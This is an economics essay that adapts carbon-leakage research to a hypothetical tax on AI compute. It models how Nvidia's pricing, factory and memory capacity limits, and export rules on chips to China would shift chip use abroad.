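Two thirds of the average leakage remained because a border adjustment works on trade in goods. It evens out the cost of making steel at home and abroad, but the taxed region still burns less coal, which makes coal cheaper for foreign power stations. Böhringer, Schneider and Asane-Otoo (2021), in *Trade in Carbon and Carbon Tariffs*, add that electricity accounts for a growing share of emissions outside the OECD. Countries hardly trade electricity, so a tariff can't target those emissions directly.

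Simulations by Boeters and Bollen show why it would be wrong to read the EMF 29 figures as attributing one third of leakage to relocation and two thirds to fuel prices. In their standard model with frozen fuel prices, Europe's leakage was −1 percent, so there was no relocation to prevent. A full border adjustment still lowered it to about −10 percent, meaning that emissions abroad fell below what they would have been without any policy. With flexible fuel prices, the same measure reduced Europe's leakage from 33 to 27 percent, because it made foreign industry emit less and so offset part of the leakage caused by fuel prices.

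Other models give very different figures for how much border taxes reduce leakage. The review by Elliott and Fullerton includes two simulations. Border taxes lowered leakage from 10 to 7 percent under an American climate bill, and from 15 to 3 percent under a 20 percent cut across the OECD. Böhringer, Schneider and Asane-Otoo find that carbon tariffs remove 64 to 80 percent of leakage, depending on which year's data they use. The one third in EMF 29 is a middling result, and there's no reason to expect the same fraction in another market.

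For compute, the equivalent would be a charge on AI services imported from the untaxed region. Like a token tax on consumption, it would discourage relocation but still leave chips cheaper for foreign developers.

### The case for negative leakage

In *Negative Leakage* (2011), Fullerton, Karney and Baylis questioned whether leakage had to be positive. Their model has two goods, each from its own sector or region, and a fixed stock of capital that can move between them. A higher carbon tax on one good leads consumers to buy more of the other, which is ordinary leakage. But the taxed firms also replace carbon with capital, for instance by building wind turbines. That draws capital away from the untaxed sector, which then produces and emits less.

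For a small rise of τ percent in the carbon price, emissions in the untaxed sector change by the following percentage:

α · θ · (σU − σY) · τ

Here α is the taxed sector's share of all capital, and θ is carbon's share of that sector's costs. σU measures how easily consumers switch between the two goods, and σY measures how easily the taxed firms replace carbon with capital. Leakage is negative when σY is larger than σU, because the taxed firms then absorb more capital than they release by selling less.

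Elliott and Fullerton looked for this effect in a full-scale model. They taxed only electricity, since consumers can't easily replace it and power companies can replace fossil fuels with capital. They began with a tax in the United States alone and extended it to the whole world in eight steps. In the final step, leakage from electricity to the rest of the economy could be highly positive or slightly negative, depending on the elasticities. They pointed out that most earlier models had excluded the effect by assuming that labour and capital never cross borders.

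The simple form of the theory assumes that the supply of carbon is perfectly elastic, so lower demand in one sector doesn't make fuel cheaper for the other. Two papers in 2013 modeled fuel supply as inelastic instead.

Carbone treated the world as a single economy and taxed carbon in the electricity sector until its emissions fell by 20 percent. Such a tax covers one use of a fuel, much like a compute tax on training alone. With supply elasticities of 0.25 for gas, 0.5 for oil and 1 for coal, emissions rose in the rest of the economy and offset about 9.5 percent of the cut. With perfectly elastic supply, this leakage dropped to 2 percent, and some combinations of the other elasticities made it negative, down to −8.5 percent. Carbone found no negative leakage with the usual elasticities or with inelastic supply.

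Winchester and Rausch tested conditions more favourable to negative leakage. They modelled five regions of the United States, between which labour and capital move more freely than between countries, and taxed carbon dioxide in the West at $30 a tonne. They also held the price of crude oil fixed, which removes one source of positive leakage. Leakage was still positive in every run. In a simpler model with two regions, they got negative leakage only when the supply elasticity was very high, because emissions can fall in both regions only if fuel producers cut output by more than the taxed region cuts its own use.

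The same argument applies to chips. A compute tax might lead developers to hire more researchers to get better models out of less computation. If they hired these researchers from foreign laboratories, those laboratories might train less. But if factories kept making as many chips as before, somebody would still install them, so compute use could not fall in both regions.

Leakage in Carbone's central case is 17 percent under what the paper calls perfectly inelastic supply, which is puzzling because truly fixed output should produce 100 percent leakage. Perhaps output in the model stays fixed only until the price no longer covers wages and machinery, after which producers cut back. Chip factories at full capacity may well behave like that. A small fall in demand would lower the price without idling any machines, while a large one would stop some production. Supply would then become more elastic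 as the tax rose, whereas in Boeters and Bollen's standard model it becomes less elastic.

### Newer models and estimates from past policies

Böhringer and Rosendahl find that the fuel and competitiveness channels reinforce each other, so a study that models only one of them will miss part of the total leakage. They also find that border adjustments work less well when fuel supply is less elastic, which is when the fuel channel is strongest.

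Modellers are still working out which of their assumptions produce their results. Karney, Fullerton and Baylis (2025), in *A Model of the Model*, use small theoretical models to identify seven determinants of leakage and break down the results of three large simulation models. Böhringer, Dube and colleagues (2026), in *Border Carbon Adjustments Revisited*, vary the design of border measures, how supply and demand respond to prices, and the trade data.

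Estimates based on the observed effects of real policies are much rarer. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) relates emission cuts in individual manufacturing sectors to changes in emissions abroad. The median leakage rate is about 3 percent, but the mean is 14 percent, because rates are far higher in small open economies and in industries such as basic metals.

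These figures cover leakage through trade, so they can't be used to check the simulated price channel. Statistical studies of policy usually compare countries or industries with a stricter rule to those without it. A lower world coal price affects both groups, so its effect cancels out in the comparison. Similarly, if a compute tax made chips cheaper everywhere outside the taxed region, researchers would have no unaffected country from which to estimate what chips would have cost without the tax.

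### From fuels to chips

The leakage formula gives a way to judge whether the carbon figures could apply to chips. If the price channel were the only source of leakage, the EMF 29 mean of 12 percent would imply that suppliers cut output by about seven times as much as foreign buyers increase their purchases. Boeters and Bollen's figure for Europe, 33 percent, would imply a ratio of two to one. Chip makers with full factories and a waiting list are unlikely to make cuts on either scale in the first year of a tax, but given more time they might do so by building fewer new factories.

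Resale could matter even more than new production, because AI chips last for years and a tax on their use applies to those already installed. Suppose firms in the taxed region own two million chips and sell 2 percent of them, or 40,000, abroad because the tax makes them less profitable to run. That is more than the 26,250 chips that moved abroad in the earlier example with a 20 percent tax and fixed supply. Export rules could block some of these sales, though owners might still rent the chips to foreign developers.

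Market power, by contrast, probably reduces leakage. Most carbon models assume that fuel producers take the world price as given, but in *Unilateral Climate Policy* leakage from EU policy falls from almost 20 percent to less than 10 percent when OPEC is modeled as a dominant producer. Nvidia's position in AI chips is at least as strong as OPEC's in oil, though Nvidia may use it differently.

The last column of the table is inferred from how the two markets work. Nobody has estimated the size of these biases, so they can't be added up.

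| Difference | Fossil fuels | AI chips | Carbon figures as a guide to chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | Owners can sell later what they leave in the ground now | Making chips uses up no deposit, and idle factory time is lost for good | Too high where the model includes depletion; most models leave it out, which suits chips |
| Storage | Fuel keeps most of its value in the ground or in a tank | Unsold chips lose value as better ones come out, so sellers have reason to discount them quickly | Too low in the first year or two |
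| Speed of new supply | Mines and wells take years to open, but output from old wells declines unless producers keep drilling | Factories also take years to build, and existing ones can keep up their output | Too low while factories are full; perhaps too high later, if makers cancel expansions |
| Number of sellers | Many producers of coal; a powerful cartel in oil | One leading designer, one main manufacturer and three makers of high-bandwidth memory | Probably too high, if sellers cut output to protect their prices |
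| Quality change | A tonne of coal gives the same energy every year | New chips do more computation per dollar, and sales of current chips pay for their development | Too high, if lower sales slow progress for buyers everywhere |
| Resale | Users burn fuel once | Owners can sell or rent out chips for years | Too low, especially for a tax on use |

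## What changes when one seller sets the price

Nvidia chooses its own price, so when a tax drives away some of its customers, it may earn more at a different price. It might cut the price, leave it alone or even raise it. Its choice depends partly on things that make no difference under competition, such as whether it can charge different prices in different regions.

The simplest case is a monopolist, a seller with no close rivals. Suppose Nvidia sells a million chips a year at $30,000 each, three quarters of them in the taxed region. Each chip costs Nvidia $7,500 however many it sells, so its margin is 75 percent of the price, close to its actual margin. The tax is $6,000 per chip. Demand is linear, so each extra dollar on the price reduces annual sales by 33.3 chips in the taxed region and 11.1 elsewhere. Under these assumptions, $30,000 is the most profitable price before the tax.

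### Separate prices for each region

If Nvidia can set a price for each region, the tax gives it no reason to change the price abroad. The foreign buyers and the cost of supplying them are the same, so $30,000 is still the most profitable price there and leakage through the price channel is zero.

In the taxed region, Nvidia absorbs half of the tax. With straight-line demand, a monopolist's best price lies halfway between its unit cost and the price at which it would lose its last customer. The tax lowers that second price, $52,500 here, by $6,000, so Nvidia's best price falls by $3,000. Buyers pay $33,000 including the tax and buy 100,000 fewer chips.

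Separate prices only work if buyers can't resell. When the government taxes the purchase, nobody has a reason to resell chips abroad, because a chip costs $33,000 in the taxed region and $30,000 elsewhere. But when it taxes the use of chips, a company can buy one in the taxed region for $27,000, ship it abroad and never pay the tax. Microsoft and Google wouldn't need a middleman, because they run data centres in many countries. To prevent this, Nvidia would have to specify the chips' location in its contracts and check that buyers comply.

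### One price for the whole world

Now suppose Nvidia has to charge everyone the same price p. Let bT and bU be the slopes of taxed and untaxed demand, B their sum, c the unit cost and t the tax. If A is the number of chips that buyers would want at a price of zero, Nvidia sells A − Bp − bT·t chips and earns p − c on each. Its profit is highest when

p = (A − bT·t + B·c) / 2B

Each dollar of tax therefore lowers the price by bT/2B dollars, or 37.5 cents when the taxed region has three quarters of the slope. Nvidia cuts its price by $2,250. Taxed buyers pay $3,750 more and buy 125,000 fewer chips, while untaxed buyers buy 25,000 more, so the leakage rate is 20 percent. World sales fall by 100,000, as they do with separate prices, but the single price shifts 25,000 chips abroad.

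Price-taking sellers with the same costs would cause no leakage. Competition would already have pushed their price down to $7,500, and they couldn't go lower. Nvidia has a margin, and it gives up some of it to keep taxed customers. Since it charges everyone the same price, customers abroad get the discount too.

The leakage rate is bU / (B + bU). The competitive formula, written with slopes, is the same but with the slope of supply in place of B. A monopolist with flat costs therefore causes as much leakage as competitive makers whose supply line has the same slope as demand. If unit costs rise with output and competitive makers would have a supply slope of S, the equivalent slope for a monopolist is BS/(B + S), which is smaller than S unless S is zero. So with straight-line demand, market power raises the leakage rate unless the supply slope is zero, in which case the rate is 100 percent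 either way. For a very small taxing region facing a monopolist with flat costs, the rate approaches 50 percent.

This result seems to contradict the carbon simulations, where market power reduced leakage, but it depends on the strong assumption that demand is a straight line. With straight-line demand, buyers become more sensitive, in percentage terms, as the price rises, so a seller whose customers face a new tax gains a lot by cutting its price to offset part of the tax. If the demand elasticity is instead the same at every price and in both regions, a percentage tax removes the same fraction of taxed sales whatever Nvidia charges. Nvidia then faces a smaller market with the same elasticity e. Its best price is c·e/(e − 1), which doesn't depend on the size of the market, so the price doesn't change and leakage is zero.

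The form of the tax also matters. The table shows each kind of demand under each kind of tax, using an elasticity of 1.33 for constant-elasticity demand.

| Demand | Tax | Nvidia's price | Taxed purchases | Untaxed purchases | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $6,000 per chip | −$2,250 | −125,000 | +25,000 | 20% |
| Straight line | 20% of the price | −$3,420 | −63,000 | +38,000 | 60% |
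| Constant elasticity | $6,000 per chip | +$12,400 | −353,000 | −92,000 | −26% |
| Constant elasticity | 20% of the price | 0 | −162,000 | 0 | 0% |

With straight-line demand, a percentage tax leads to a bigger price cut than a fixed tax does, because a lower price also shrinks the tax bill. When the elasticity is constant, a fixed tax makes Nvidia's price a smaller part of what taxed buyers pay, so they react less to changes in that price, and Nvidia raises it. That a $6,000 tax would add $12,400 to the price of a chip is not a realistic prediction. The figure mostly shows how extreme it is to assume that the elasticity stays at 1.33 however expensive chips become.

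What separates these outcomes for a fixed tax is pass-through. Suppose Nvidia's price rises by ρ dollars when its unit cost rises by one dollar. If demand has the same shape in both regions and the tax is small, Nvidia's price falls by the following fraction of the tax, where sT is the taxed region's share of purchases:

sT · (1 − ρ)

The pass-through rate, ρ, is one half when demand is a straight line and 4 when demand has a constant elasticity of 1.33. When ρ is exactly 1, the pre-tax price doesn't change. How Nvidia has responded to rising costs is evidence of how it would respond to a tax.

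Buyers in the two regions may also differ in how sensitive they are to price. If the elasticity of demand is 1.2 in the taxed region and 1.8 abroad, a 20 percent tax makes Nvidia's customers more price-sensitive on average. Nvidia then lowers its price by 6 percent, and leakage is about 29 percent. If foreign developers are the less sensitive group, Nvidia raises its price and they buy fewer chips.

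### Full factories and waiting lists

All of this assumes that Nvidia can get as many chips as it wants at a constant cost. Suppose instead that factories can make only 850,000 a year. Under straight-line demand and a single price, Nvidia would charge $33,375, the price at which buyers want exactly that many. After the $6,000 tax, it still wants to sell all 850,000, so it cuts its price by $4,500. Taxed buyers buy 50,000 fewer chips and untaxed buyers buy 50,000 more, so the leakage rate is 100 percent. A monopolist and a crowd of price takers behave the same way here because both want to use all the factory capacity.

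The capacity limit has to keep binding after the tax, and whether it does depends on how large the shortage was beforehand. In this example, the tax lowers the number of chips Nvidia wants to sell from 1 million to 900,000. If the factories could make 950,000, Nvidia would leave 50,000 of that capacity unused after the tax, and leakage would be 43 percent.

Separate prices also stop protecting against leakage when capacity is limited. If Nvidia can't make another chip, the cost of selling one in the taxed region is the sale it gives up abroad. With 850,000 chips and separate prices, Nvidia lowers its foreign price by $2,250 and moves 25,000 chips to the untaxed region. That is half as many as under a single price, but leakage is still 100 percent.

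Nvidia may also have been charging less than customers were willing to pay and making them wait. Suppose developers order 1.2 million chips at the list price, 900,000 of them in the taxed region, while factories make a million. Nvidia fills five sixths of every order. If a 20 percent tax cuts taxed orders by 14 percent, total orders drop to 1,074,000. Orders would still exceed supply, so Nvidia has no reason to lower its price, but it can now fill 93 percent of every order. Foreign developers get about 29,300 more chips and taxed developers get 29,300 fewer, and this leakage would not show up in price data.

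The result would change if Nvidia allocated its chips differently. Suppose it has promised each customer a fixed number, and every customer still wants that number after the tax. The government then collects revenue and the queue gets shorter, but the list price stays the same and both regions install as many chips as before. Nvidia comes under pressure to cut the list price only when orders fall below what factories can make.

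### Two models of OPEC

Oil is the one market where economists have studied leakage with a powerful seller. *Unilateral Climate Policy* compares accounts of how OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, behaves. OPEC might hold its output fixed, since its members work to quotas that they revise about twice a year. It might defend a price, as it did between 2000 and 2005, when it targeted $22 to $28 a barrel. It might aim for the revenue its members' budgets need. Or it might maximize profit as a dominant producer, allowing for how buyers and other oil producers respond to the price.

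When the EU puts a price on carbon, OPEC, as the dominant producer, may find it profitable to cut supply so far that oil becomes more expensive. People outside the EU then burn less oil, so leakage through the oil market turns negative and the overall leakage rate roughly halves. If the EU also charges a carbon tariff on imported goods, overall leakage is 4 percent, compared with 14 percent when OPEC takes the price as given.

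A monopolist facing linear demand would never raise its price because of a tax. So market power alone can't explain the result, and the design of EU policy is probably part of the explanation. The EU pursues its target mainly through a trading system that caps emissions. Under a cap, a rise in the oil price lowers the price of permits, so buyers inside the EU pay about the same overall and barely cut back. The exporter can then take money that would otherwise have gone to the permit sellers. Strand, whom the paper cites, found that fuel importers get a lower price from an exporter when they use a tax instead of cap-and-trade.

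The difference is large in the chip example. Suppose the government replaces the $6,000 tax with tradable permits for 625,000 chips, the number taxed buyers would buy under the tax. Nvidia can now raise its price to $33,750 without losing domestic sales, because taxed buyers still want 625,000 chips at that price. The permits become worthless, and foreign developers buy 42,000 fewer chips than before. The leakage rate is −33 percent, compared with +20 percent under the tax. The OPEC result may therefore be a better guide to a cap on compute than to a tax on it.

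The effect also depends on how much of the market the seller controls. *Unilateral Emission Pricing and OPEC's Behaviour* (Böhringer, Rosendahl and Schneider, 2018) found that the sizes of the climate coalition and the cartel strongly affect how far OPEC can protect its profits and reduce leakage. Subsidies for oil use inside OPEC and links between oil and gas prices made no real difference. Data give some support to the assumption that OPEC uses its power. *OPEC's Market Power* (Golombek, Irarrazabal and Ma, 2013) fitted a model of a dominant firm with smaller competitors to quarterly oil prices from 1986 to 2009 and found that OPEC did exercise market power.

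*A Third Benefit of Joint Non-OPEC Carbon Taxes* (Dong and Whalley, 2009) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It simulates a uniform carbon tax in every country outside OPEC, using 2006 data and treating oil as the only energy source. A 10 percent tax lowers the seller's price by 8.0 percent and raises the buyer's price by only 1.2 percent, so oil producers bear most of it. OPEC's members, which don't pay the tax, use 48 percent more oil. The paper's percentage changes and oil consumption figures together imply that this extra use cancels about 88 percent of the reduction elsewhere. Its estimate that world emissions fall by 2.1 percent implies a smaller offset, but still more than half.

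OPEC doesn't act as a monopolist in Dong and Whalley's model, despite the paper's title. Every region, OPEC included, produces oil until the cost of the last barrel equals the price. Dong and Whalley assume monopoly only when they choose the demand elasticity, e. They use the economist Abba Lerner's rule that at a monopolist's best price, the margin as a share of the price equals 1/e. At that price, a 1 percent price cut loses 1 percent of revenue on existing sales, and the margin on the e percent of extra sales offsets the loss. With oil at $60 a barrel and an extraction cost of $12, the margin is 80 percent and the elasticity is 1.25. Because every seller in the model behaves competitively, an OPEC that set its price strategically might not accept the price fall that Dong and Whalley calculate.

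These papers are more about money than leakage. In *Joint non-OPEC carbon taxes and the transfer of OPEC monopoly rents*, Dong and Whalley (2012) argue that large importers such as the United States, the EU and China have a clear incentive to act together, since exporters would then bear part or all of their taxes. In *Battle for Climate and Scarcity Rents*, Kagan, van der Ploeg and Withagen model a game between an oil importer, Industria, and an oil exporter, Oilrabia. Industria uses its carbon tax to take part of Oilrabia's profit, while Oilrabia uses its oil price to take part of the value of Industria's climate policy.

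A tax designed to win this struggle could cause a lot of leakage. In 1980, Lerner proposed a 100 percent tax on the difference between OPEC's price and the inflation-adjusted price before OPEC. Each dollar OPEC added to its price would then cost buyers two. Suppose the taxed region does the same with chips, taxing the whole difference between Nvidia's price and its $7,500 cost. With a single world price and straight-line demand, Nvidia cuts its price by almost a third, to about $20,400. Taxed buyers pay $33,200 and buy 107,000 fewer chips, while foreign developers buy 107,000 more, so world sales don't change.

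### Nvidia's margin and its price rises

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia made $115.8 billion in revenue, 93 percent of it from data centres. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of the products sold, was 74.8 percent. If Nvidia is charging its most profitable price, Lerner's rule implies an elasticity of demand of 1.34, meaning that a 1 percent price increase would lose it about 1.3 percent of its sales.

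Gross margin is a rough guide, though. It averages over everything Nvidia sells, including gaming graphics cards. It also counts some costs that don't depend on the number of chips and omits others that might, such as customer support. Shortages cause a deeper problem. If Nvidia would like to sell more chips at a lower price but can't get them, its margin is higher than the rule implies and the true elasticity is above 1.34. If it is holding its price down while customers queue, the rule gives no elasticity at all, because a small price rise would lose it no sales.

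Nvidia's revenue rose by 103 percent in a year, while its gross margin rose by only 1.4 percentage points. This is consistent with a monopolist facing constant elasticity of demand, whose profit-maximizing price is a fixed multiple of its cost. But the figures would look the same if Nvidia were keeping prices steady and letting its waiting list grow.

Rising memory costs provide a better test, because the monopoly cases differ in pass-through. An August Bloomberg report, which Fortune ran as *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), says some of Nvidia's largest customers had learned that servers containing its chips would in many cases cost over 15 percent more from early 2027. The companies that build servers for Microsoft, Google and Oracle had passed on the notice. The report cites unnamed people familiar with the process, and Nvidia didn't respond to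 requests for comment. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that a few days later Huang, then still chief executive, said the gross margin would drop to between 72 and 73 percent next year as Nvidia absorbed higher costs.

Nvidia's profit per chip can rise even as its percentage margin falls, though both articles present the lower margin as a concession to its suppliers. Suppose Nvidia raises its prices by 15 percent and its margin falls from 74.8 to 72.5 percent. For every $100 it used to charge, its cost rises from about $25 to $32 and its price rises from $100 to $115, more than twice the increase in cost. A pass-through above 1 would mean that Nvidia is nearer to the constant-elasticity case than to the straight line. It would then respond to a fixed tax per chip by keeping its price the same or raising it, and the price channel would be weak or negative.

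This calculation deserves little weight. The 15 percent applies to whole servers, which contain parts that Nvidia may not sell, and the increase varies with chip generation and memory size. Demand was also growing fast, so Nvidia may have raised prices partly to catch up with what buyers were already willing to pay, and that part of the increase would be weak evidence about pass-through. The episode does show that Nvidia adjusts prices for its largest customers when conditions change, rather than relying on queues alone.

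There is less evidence on whether prices differ by region. Nvidia sells to a few very large customers, so it could negotiate a different price with each. The Bloomberg report describes price increases that vary by product and mentions no difference between countries. To keep leakage at zero, Nvidia would have to give a discount only to buyers who owe the tax. Price differences for other reasons, such as order size, would not have that effect.

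Commitments to suppliers could push Nvidia towards selling a fixed number of chips. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts the company's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. To the extent that these oblige Nvidia to take delivery of parts, it has to pay for them whether or not it sells the chips. If demand dropped unexpectedly, Nvidia would be better off selling chips at a low price than leaving the parts in a warehouse. If the tax were announced well before it took effect, Nvidia would have time to order fewer parts.

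### Rivals and memory makers

A monopolist would never choose a price at which the elasticity is below 1, because it could charge more, sell less and collect more revenue. An elasticity of 1.34 for Nvidia is compatible with the 0.7 used earlier for the whole market, because Nvidia's figure also includes customers it loses to other suppliers. When Nvidia raises its price, some customers buy fewer chips, and others switch to AMD, an American rival, or to chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

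A tax on every AI chip gives buyers no reason to switch brands, so Nvidia loses fewer sales to it than to a price increase of its own. With a market elasticity of 0.7, Nvidia loses 105,000 sales to the $6,000 tax at the old price, compared with 200,000 in the monopoly example. If rivals leave their prices alone and demand is a straight line, Nvidia's best response is to cut its price by about $1,200 instead of $2,250. Some of the extra chips it sells abroad will replace AMD's or Google's, so total compute in the untaxed region rises by less than Nvidia's sales do.

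More competition would also bring prices closer to cost. If three equal designers with flat costs each chose how many chips to sell, the world price would fall by 19 percent of the tax and leakage would be about 8 percent, down from 20 percent with a single seller. Nvidia does not yet face that much competition. Fortune notes a lack of viable alternatives to its products. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta have their own chip programmes but still depend on Nvidia to fill their data centres. If a tax led them to install fewer chips, they would probably cut purchases from Nvidia first, since their own chips don't carry Nvidia's margin.

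Rivals matter more when parts are scarce. AMD, Google and Amazon need memory from the same three companies as Nvidia, and Fortune expects their progress to depend on getting it. A monopolist could protect its price by ordering fewer chips, but if Nvidia did this and gave up part of its memory supply, its rivals could use that memory to make their own chips, some of which would go to the untaxed region. OPEC also protects its price by cutting supply, but its competitors can't pump the oil it leaves in the ground.

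Memory makers may also absorb part of the fall in demand. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have been raising prices because they can't keep up with orders. If a compute tax reduces those orders, memory becomes cheaper, and so do Nvidia's AI chips everywhere they are sold. This creates a price channel even if Nvidia sets prices separately for each region.

Suppose the memory makers can supply exactly enough for a million chips and have no other customers. With separate prices, the $6,000 tax would lead Nvidia to order memory for 100,000 fewer chips. To sell all their memory, the makers would have to charge $4,500 less per chip. Nvidia would pass on half of that reduction to buyers in both regions. Foreign developers would then buy 25,000 more chips, and leakage would return to 100 percent. Memory makers would bear most of the tax, rather than Nvidia.

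A $4,500 reduction is implausible when the entire chip costs $7,500 to supply. Memory makers also have other customers, and Fortune reports that Apple and Qualcomm have also raised their prices because of chip shortages. As AI orders fell, memory makers could shift some production to phones and computers well before their prices dropped that far. World sales of AI chips would then fall, and less of the discount would reach developers abroad.

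## How far chip production can respond to price

The leakage rate depends heavily on the supply elasticity for AI chips, which nobody appears to have estimated. The available figures on factory capacity, orders and construction times are better evidence of how much chip makers can produce than of how much they would choose to produce at a lower price.

A factory that already runs day and night can't make more chips when the price rises. It could make fewer when the price falls, but its owner has already paid for the building and machines, so cutting output would save only materials, power and some wages. Output therefore stays at capacity until the price has fallen a long way, and the supply elasticity is close to zero for a modest fall in demand.

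### The scarcest input

Every AI chip needs a processor cut from a silicon wafer, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and advanced packaging. More of one can't make up for less of another. If suppliers can provide W wafers, H memory stacks and P units of packaging, and each chip takes w, h and k of these, the capacity limit is

min(W/w, H/h, P/k)

Suppose there are enough wafers for 1.2 million chips, enough packaging for 1.1 million and enough memory for 1 million. Ten percent more memory would raise output by 100,000 chips, while 10 percent more wafers would not change it.

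The supply of chips can be more elastic than the supply of their scarcest part. Suppose memory makes up a fifth of a chip's price and all other costs stay the same. If the chip price falls by 1 percent, the price of memory must fall by 5 percent. If memory makers supply 0.1 percent less for each 1 percent fall in their own price, chip output drops by 0.5 percent, so the supply elasticity for chips is 0.5. This result holds only if the memory makers bear the price fall. If Nvidia absorbs it by accepting a lower margin, the memory makers have no reason to produce less.

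### Advanced wafers

The most useful public survey of these inputs is *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (March 2026), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. According to IFP, TSMC has almost 90 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced processors. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said demand for 3-nanometre wafers, which Nvidia's newest chips need, was three times what the company could make. Some customers were reportedly offering double the usual price.

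TSMC planned to expand its 3-nanometre capacity, with estimates for the end of 2026 ranging from 140,000 to 200,000 wafers a month. IFP judged even the higher figure far too low to meet demand. Part of the increase comes from converting older production lines, which share 85 to 90 percent of their tools with the newer ones.

With so many unfilled orders, a tax could reduce demand a lot without idling any machines. At unchanged chip prices, the 20 percent tax in the earlier examples cuts taxed orders by 14 percent. If the taxed region places three quarters of all orders, world demand falls from 3 times capacity to about 2.7 times. Real demand probably exceeds capacity by less than this, because customers who expect to get only part of an order have a reason to order more than they need.

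AI companies also compete for wafers with phone makers such as Apple. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that IFP cites, expected AI to take about 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Even if TSMC makes a fixed number of wafers, fewer will go into AI chips if a lower price attracts other buyers. If AI's share of the wafers is a and the other buyers' demand elasticity is e, the elasticity of supply to AI with respect to the wafer price is

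e(1 − a)/a

If total wafer output is fixed and other buyers' demand has a price elasticity of 0.5, the elasticity of wafer supply to AI is 0.33 when AI takes 60 percent of the wafers and 0.08 when it takes 86 percent. As AI's share rises, other buyers can absorb less of a fall in AI demand.

### High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had sold their entire HBM output for 2026 by the time IFP wrote. Micron could meet only half to two thirds of its customers' demand for memory of all kinds. Samsung planned to add nearly 50 percent to its HBM capacity by the end of the year, but it had only about a fifth of the market, so this would increase world capacity by only 10 percent. SK Hynix and Micron were building new factories that would not reach mass production before 2027.

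Memory production has bottlenecks too. Makers turn ordinary memory into HBM by etching vertical channels through the silicon, filling them with copper and bonding the layers into a stack. One company, Hanmi, supplies nearly all of SK Hynix's bonding machines. IFP thinks these machines limit SK Hynix's output at least as much as the supply of memory wafers does.

Memory can also move between products. Nvidia reportedly cancelled its new gaming chips for 2026 and planned to cut production of some existing ones by 30 to 40 percent, to free memory for AI. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* says that high memory prices also held back sales of consumer PCs in the three months to July. So AI companies got some of their memory by outbidding other users, who would presumably buy more if AI demand weakened. This is the best evidence that the supply of AI chips responds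 to price at all within a year, although it comes from a period of rising prices.

### Packaging and substrates

Nearly all leading AI chips need TSMC's CoWoS packaging, which in March was fully booked until at least the middle of 2026. Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for the year, more than half of TSMC's expected CoWoS output. TSMC reportedly could not give Google all the packaging it asked for, so Google would probably have taken some of any capacity Nvidia gave up. CoWoS has few customers outside AI, so phone and PC makers would not use spare packaging capacity, though they might use spare wafers and memory.

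Capacity has started to grow outside TSMC. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it was working with Amkor and SPIL to expand advanced packaging. It also signed an agreement with Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of substrates, the boards on which packaged chips sit. Kinsus plans to increase the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. It expects production to begin in the second half of 2027 and aims to complete the expansion by the third quarter of 2028. Even expanding an existing site can therefore take nearly two years.

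The wider shortage had not ended by the summer either. In August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the growth of the leading AI developers was "limited by compute", not by demand (Fortune, 2026).

### When chips for China displace chips for Americans

IFP collected its capacity figures to propose a way to check compliance with an American export rule. In December 2025 President Trump announced that American companies could sell Nvidia's H200, a 2024 chip, to China. The rule, issued in January 2026, allows such exports case by case. The seller must certify that the exports won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips of similar or better quality for American users. The rule includes no method for checking this.

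IFP found little public evidence that any American customer would have bought the chips already in stock at the price offered to China. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and quarterly sales of the H200 and its close relative, the H100, had dropped from 791,000 to 23,000 in just over a year. The reported price for China was about $27,000. American online prices were $30,000 to $34,000, but some customers reportedly paid as little as $17,000. This wide range suggests that Nvidia's customers negotiate prices individually, so a discount for one buyer need not lower the price for others.

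For chips that still have to be made, IFP sets three conditions. Chinese orders displace American ones if:

- Both need at least one of the same manufacturing inputs.
- At least one of those shared inputs is scarce.
- Factories would otherwise have used the input for American customers.

IFP judged it very likely that H200 production in 2026 met all three. The H200 and the B200, a newer and faster Nvidia chip, use identical memory stacks, so Nvidia can switch memory between them by itself. Displacement takes longer for other chips, which use different parts from the same production lines, because TSMC or the memory makers first have to change what they produce. The chips would otherwise probably go to American buyers, since about 75 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States and American cloud companies had long backlogs. IFP inferred "near-total supply inelasticity in 2026"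 from the three full order books.

IFP's best-known estimate is based on counting memory stacks. An H200 has six and a B200 has eight, so the memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. Since a B200 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second, the United States would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. IFP presents the 75,000 as a maximum because its calculation assumes memory makers can't produce more stacks.

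IFP's most direct evidence is from early 2026, when Nvidia apparently responded to a pause in Chinese demand by making other chips for other customers instead of making less. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, and Nvidia made about 250,000 between January and early March. While it waited for Beijing to approve the imports, it reportedly stopped H200 production and moved the capacity to Vera Rubin, its newest generation of chips. It restarted H200 production later in March, after Beijing approved them.

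The exports stayed small, at least at first. In the three months to July, shipments of the H200's generation to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. At $27,000 per chip, that is fewer than about 33,000 chips, compared with the roughly one million that IFP thought the rule might allow.

### What the study implies for a compute tax

A compute tax would free up capacity in the taxed region. If American developers gave up 75,000 B200s and memory output stayed the same, Nvidia could sell 75,000 B200s elsewhere, and leakage would be 100 percent. If the only other buyers were in China and could legally buy nothing better than an H200, Nvidia could use the same memory to make 100,000 H200s. Leakage would then be 133 percent measured in chips but only 59 percent measured in computing power. Limits on the quality of exported chips can therefore reduce leakage even when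 supply is fixed, though Nvidia would have a strong incentive to look for unrestricted buyers first.

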